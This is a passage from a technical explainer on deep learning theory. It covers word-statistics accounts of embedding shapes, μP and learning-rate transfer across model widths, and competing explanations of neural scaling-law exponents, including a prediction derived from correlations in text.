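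The predicted shapes for months and years also closely matched those in large language models. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that how often two states' names occur together depends only on the distance between the states. The patterns predicted from this assumption agreed well with those in word embeddings and language models. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, similarly explains the circle of weekdays by noting that "Monday" occurs more often with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" than with other days.

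In a more demanding test, Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics on how often the months occur with one another. One might expect the circle to disappear. But in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the correct order. (The researchers left out "May", which has other meanings.)

They attribute this to the many other words whose use depends on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. If $N$ words are seasonal, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to $N$, while deleting the month pairs changes only $12\times12=144$ entries. With enough seasonal words, the change is too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors. A few highly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

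This experiment changes the proposed cause and checks the result, so it supports a causal account of word embeddings. For language models, the evidence is that the measured shapes match the predicted ones. A causal test would require training a language model on text with the seasonal pattern weakened across many words, since removing the month pairs alone should have little effect.

The word-statistics account is compatible with the neural feature ansatz. Suppose that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues and that the embedding has enough dimensions for the table of word vectors $W$ to satisfy $WW^{\top}=M$. If we treat the embedding model as a two-layer linear network that multiplies first by $W^{\top}$ and then by $W$, the first layer's NFM is $M$ and the network's AGOP is $M^2$. The NFM is then exactly the square root of the AGOP, as the two-layer ansatz requires. This match follows from the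 algebra, but the directions come from the text.

The theory is harder to apply to the moods and personas that RFMs can steer. Its tests cover time and place, and it assigns each word a fixed vector, whereas a language model's activations also depend on context. For example, Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt's context showed that "May" meant the month, the months' representations became more circular from layer to layer. Extending the theory to moods still seems plausible, because text by frightened or boastful people probably has its own word statistics, as text about winter does. A fear of buttons is a harder case, because a model must combine two familiar ideas that rarely occur together.

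## Width, scaling laws and predictions for large models

The theory of word statistics predicts the shapes of a model's representations, while theories of wide MLPs predict numbers that change as a model grows, such as the best learning rate and the loss after training on more data. Engineers measure these numbers when they plan large training runs, so the predictions are easy to check.

### Keeping features moving in a wide network

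The two-layer network $f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$ sums contributions from $n$ hidden units. If only $n$ grows, a single training step can change the output far too much. To prevent this, the output weights, the learning rates or both must shrink, and the choice determines whether the hidden units still learn.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) compared two ways of doing this. The table shows how each quantity scales with width under plain gradient descent, ignoring constants, and how it changes when the width increases from 100 to 1,000. The initial size of $w_i$ stays the same throughout.

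| Quantity | Features freeze | Features keep changing |
|---|---|---|
| Initial size of $a_i$ | $1/\sqrt n$: 0.1 → 0.032 | $1/n$: 0.01 → 0.001 |
| Learning rate for $w_i$ | constant: 1 → 1 | $n$: 100 → 1,000 |
| Learning rate for $a_i$ | $1/n$: 0.01 → 0.001 | $1/n$: 0.01 → 0.001 |
| Change in a hidden activation per step | $1/\sqrt n$: 0.1 → 0.032 | constant: 1 → 1 |

The last row follows from the first two, because the gradient for $w_i$ is proportional to $a_i$. In the frozen scaling, each hidden activation moves by about $1/\sqrt n$ and contributes $1/\sqrt n$ of that change to the output. The $n$ contributions have the same sign, so they add up to about $n\times\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\times\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}=1$. The output learns at a normal speed while the hidden units barely change, as in the neural tangent kernel limit. In the other scaling, each activation moves by about 1 and contributes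 $1/n$ of that change, so the output again moves by about 1, but the hidden units change too.

The second scaling is the one-hidden-layer case of the maximal update parameterization, or μP. It lets every layer change as much as possible without the activations or the output diverging.

By default, deep learning software usually gives $a_i$ an initial size of $1/\sqrt n$ and uses one learning rate for all the weights. If the learning rate stays fixed as $n$ grows, one step changes the output by an amount proportional to $n$. Dividing the learning rate by $n$ keeps this change from growing with $n$, but $w_i$ then moves even less than in the frozen scaling. Yang and Hu stress that this describes the infinite-width limit and that networks of ordinary width with default settings do learn features.

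They prove that if a scaling keeps an MLP of any depth stable and lets its output change, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The proof covers tanh and a smooth version of ReLU, and assumes that the number of training steps does not grow with width.

In the kernel limit, a network that starts from pretrained weights learns a new task no better than one that starts from random weights. Pretraining helps language models, so this limit can't describe how they are pretrained. Yang and Hu computed the kernel and feature-learning limits of Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors. The kernel limit gave essentially random vectors for American cities and states, while the feature-learning limit separated the cities from the states.

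### Copying learning rates from small transformers to large ones

If a training step changes the hidden activations by the same amount at every width, the best learning rate should also be about the same. Engineers could then find it with a small model and use it for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested this idea and extended the rule to Adam, which needs different learning rates because it rescales each gradient. For a transformer ten times as wide, the rule divides the learning rate of the attention and MLP matrices by ten and leaves that of the token vectors unchanged.

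The first tests used MLPs on CIFAR-10. Between widths of 256 and 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten under the default scaling but stayed the same under μP. Transformers trained on Wikipedia text showed the same difference. BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, reached a test loss of 1.683 using μP and settings copied from a 13-million-parameter model, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

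The largest test copied settings from a 40-million-parameter model to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The search for settings used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large μP model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. However, the two runs differed in more than the copied settings. By mistake, the rerun used a different form of attention, and the μP model needed higher-precision arithmetic to keep it from diverging. The μP model also did worse than the rerun on some tests, such as predicting the last word of a passage after a few examples (74.7% against 77.1%).

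Settings that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not transfer. Copying the learning rate from a small model to a large one is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a small width while the loss is still improving with width, and the infinite-width argument doesn't guarantee this. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) suggests why it happens. It splits the improvement in loss into a few leading components, which are nearly the same at every width, and a remainder, which depends on width but hardly on the learning rate. Its experiments found both this pattern and near-perfect transfer.

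Proofs cover much simpler networks. For MLPs without nonlinear functions, *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that the best learning rate approaches a non-zero constant as width grows under μP, but not under the default or frozen scaling. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), the proof keeps the input and output layers at their initial values, and a general proof is still an open problem.

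### Does μP work for the reason the theory gives?

The most serious challenge comes from Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. They found in large-scale experiments that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language model training. After that, weight decay keeps the internal representations changing at the same rate across widths. They conclude that μP acts mainly as a warm-up, a period of low learning rates at the start, and that modified warm-up schedules can largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research in which μP helps mainly early in training and keeps working only if weight decay is adjusted.

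Other evidence suggests that μP is one of several rules that work. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes a large 2024 study that questioned μP's assumption about how closely weight matrices align with the vectors they multiply, and found a different scaling that worked at least as well. In *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026), the best learning rate hardly changed with width under a different optimiser, even in a setting that violates assumptions μP theory usually needs. Researchers also disagree about whether learning rates transfer between models of different depths. They have still extended μP to other architectures and optimisers, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes.

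Even so, this is the strongest case of MLP theory carrying over to language models. Theorists derived the powers of $n$, and when experimenters changed the scaling in real transformers to match, the best learning rate stopped drifting with width. Kosson and colleagues dispute which mechanism keeps the representations changing at a steady rate for most of training, but they agree that the steady rate helps learning rates transfer.

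The theory doesn't predict which features a model learns. Its formulas depend on the widths of the layers and not on the data, so the same rule applies to a model trained on French and a model with the same layers trained on computer code. The rule sets how far the hidden activations move at each training step, and the gradients, which depend on the text, set the direction.

### From skills to a power law

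A neural scaling law describes how a model's test loss falls as its training data, parameters or computation increase. For $P$ training tokens it has the form

$$L(P)=L_\infty+c\,P^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of data would remove and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ is usually small. If it is 0.2, ten times as much data leaves 63% of the removable loss, and halving that loss takes 32 times as much data.

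One explanation, the quantization model that Eric Michaud and co-authors proposed in 2023, treats a language model's knowledge as a long list of separate skills. The model learns the most useful skills first, and these are the ones that text calls for most often. Suppose that failing to have skill $k$ adds $k^{-(1+a)}$ to the loss, for some positive number $a$. After the model has learned the first $n$ skills, the loss that remains is

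$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+a)}\approx\int_n^\infty k^{-(1+a)}\,dk=\frac{n^{-a}}{a}.$$

With $a=0.5$, this is 0.2 after 100 skills and 0.02 after 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in skills cuts the remaining loss tenfold. The overall curve will look smooth even if the model learns each skill suddenly, like a step of a staircase function. The 101st skill, for example, removes only about 0.5% of the remaining loss.

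To turn skills into data, suppose that the model needs to see a skill some fixed number of times to learn it. Skill $n$ comes up about $P\,n^{-(1+a)}$ times in $P$ examples, so the number of learned skills grows as $P^{1/(1+a)}$ and the remaining loss falls as

$$P^{-a/(1+a)}.$$

With $a=0.5$, the exponent is one third, and the hundredfold increase in skills requires 1,000 times as much data. If model size is the limit instead, and each skill takes up the same amount of room, a model 100 times as large would be enough.

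The weak point is the value of $a$. The derivation assumes that the usefulness of skills follows a power law, and shows that the loss then follows one too. Nobody has a list of the skills that text requires, so researchers can't measure $a$ directly and use it to predict a loss curve.

### Networks as wide as their inputs

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) derives the ordered list of skills from an actual learning problem. The target is a teacher network with one hidden layer, whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. Such extensive-width networks lie between multi-index targets, which depend on a few directions, and the far wider networks of kernel theory. The output weight of the teacher's $i$-th hidden unit is proportional to $i^{-b}$, with $b > 1/2$, so later units contribute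 less to the output.

They ask how well the best possible learner could do with $N$ noisy examples. It can detect unit $i$ only if

$$\frac{N}{d}\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}$$

exceeds a threshold, where $v_i$ is the unit's output weight, $\Delta$ is the variance of the noise and $\varepsilon$ is the learner's remaining error. As $N$ increases, the units become learnable one after another, each with a sudden jump. The number of learnable units grows as $(N/d)^{1/(2b)}$, and the error falls as

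$$N^{1/(2b)-1}$$

until every unit is learnable, after which it falls as $1/N$.

This is the skill derivation with $a=2b-1$, since a unit's contribution to the error is proportional to $v_i^2$, or $i^{-2b}$. The exponents for data agree exactly, so with $b=0.75$ both arguments give an error that falls as $N^{-1/3}$. However, the analysis here derives the order of learning and the threshold, which the quantization model assumes.

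In an experiment with 200 inputs, 100 teacher units and $b=1$, networks trained with Adam came close to the predicted exponents if the student had about as many hidden units as the data could identify. Wider students overfitted. The students passed over a fixed dataset 10,000 times, which may explain why this result differs from *Tensor Programs V*, in which wider transformers did better throughout training.

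The link with skills no longer holds when the teacher has a second hidden layer. The best learner then learns nothing until $N$ is comparable to $d$ times the width of the first layer, when it abruptly learns the first layer and the most important second-layer units together. Beyond that point, the error falls as $1/N$ for any distribution of output weights. The relative importance of the features changes only the constant, so a power law in importance need not appear in the loss of a deeper network. The calculations for both kinds of teacher are heuristic and use random numbers as inputs, although simulations support them.

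*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that this kind of theory is relevant to language models. It studies MLPs with about as many training examples as parameters, and efficient training of language models also increases tokens and parameters in equal proportion. With enough data, the hidden units of an optimal network come to match those of its target network, starting in the shallow layers and spreading to the deep ones. The optimal network then has a lower error than a model with fixed random features, even when that model has about three times as many parameters. Practical training methods, however, can get stuck in worse solutions. The theory covers only networks that have finished training, and Barbier and colleagues present its relevance to language models as a hope.

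### Other routes to a power law

Superposition, the packing of features into overlapping directions, gives a power law without assuming a list of skills. Two random directions in a space of $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. If interference between features causes most of the loss, doubling the model's width should roughly halve the loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which superposition produced power laws even though the features did not follow one.

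Explanations from data geometry assume that natural data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. With $P$ examples spread over a surface of $D$ dimensions, the distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour shrinks as $P^{-1/D}$. A predictor that copies the nearest example makes errors proportional to that distance, so its squared error falls as $P^{-2/D}$. For $D=10$, the exponent is 0.2. A predictor that draws straight lines between examples has a smaller squared error, of order $P^{-4/D}$, so an exponent of 0.2 would then imply 20 dimensions. Researchers can therefore fit almost any exponent unless they know both the dimension and how the model interpolates.

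Kernel theory predicts scaling exponents from how fast a kernel's eigenvalues decay and how well its leading eigenfunctions match the target. A network that learns features changes those eigenvalues as it trains. In *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, Nakamuta and Teramae (2026) solved for this change in a two-layer linear network whose input variances and target strengths both follow power laws. If both exponents are 1, the eigenvalues of the hidden representation initially decay with an exponent of 1. During rich training, this decay exponent can rise towards 4, then settle near 1.5 if both layers learn, or 2 if mainly the first one does. In the lazy regime, it stays close to 1. Nonlinear networks showed similar changes in simulations. A scaling theory that treats the initial eigenvalues as fixed could therefore predict the wrong exponent for a network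 in the rich regime.

So many mechanisms produce power laws that observing a power law in a language model's loss is very weak evidence for any one of them. A convincing theory would have to predict the exponent before it is measured.

### An exponent predicted from text

Cagnetta and colleagues did this for two collections of text, and they describe their theory as the first to do so for language models and natural text. They start from a limit on how far back in a text a model can find useful information. Words that are far apart are only weakly correlated, and a model needs a lot of text to distinguish a weak correlation from chance.

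1. The correlation between tokens $n$ positions apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$.
2. With $P$ training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about $1/\sqrt P$. The model can therefore detect connections up to a distance of about $n^*=P^{1/(2\beta)}$.
3. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$ tokens, approaches its minimum as $n^{-\gamma}$.
4. If the model makes good use of everything within reach, its removable loss is proportional to $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, which gives
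$$L(P)-L_\infty\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

TinyStories is a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles. The last two columns show what the formulas imply for ten times as much data.

| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent | Growth in usable context | Removable loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 3.7 times | 65% |
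| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 3.4 times | 72% |

The researchers then trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of text. The measured exponents were consistent with the predictions, though on TinyStories the result depended on how many points of the curve they included. They also plotted a separate loss curve for each context length, and the curves nearly coincided once the axes were rescaled using $\beta$ and $\gamma$. This is a stricter check than a single slope because it tests whether each context length becomes useful when the theory predicts it should.

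The prediction depends partly on trained models. Counting every possible context is impossible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from how loss falls with context length in the models trained on the most data, whereas the prediction concerns how loss falls with the amount of data. The estimates also agreed across several architectures, including some that are not transformers, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. On WikiText, correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and they used the first.

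The experiments reached usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and nobody has checked whether the same two numbers still determine the exponent at that scale.

This success owes little to MLP theory, since the formula contains no weights, hidden units or features. The network matters only in the fourth step, which assumes that it quickly learns to use the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that assumption to fail for kernel machines and shallow networks, which would need far too many examples as the context grows. If they are right, a two-layer MLP trained on the same text would have a much worse exponent.

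Simon and colleagues count this result as progress, but they think no framework can yet reliably predict exponents across realistic settings. They think the data probably largely determine the exponents, but they leave open how much the architecture and the optimiser contribute. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues also applies only when data are the bottleneck. It gives no exponents for parameters or computation, which companies also need when they decide how large a model to train.
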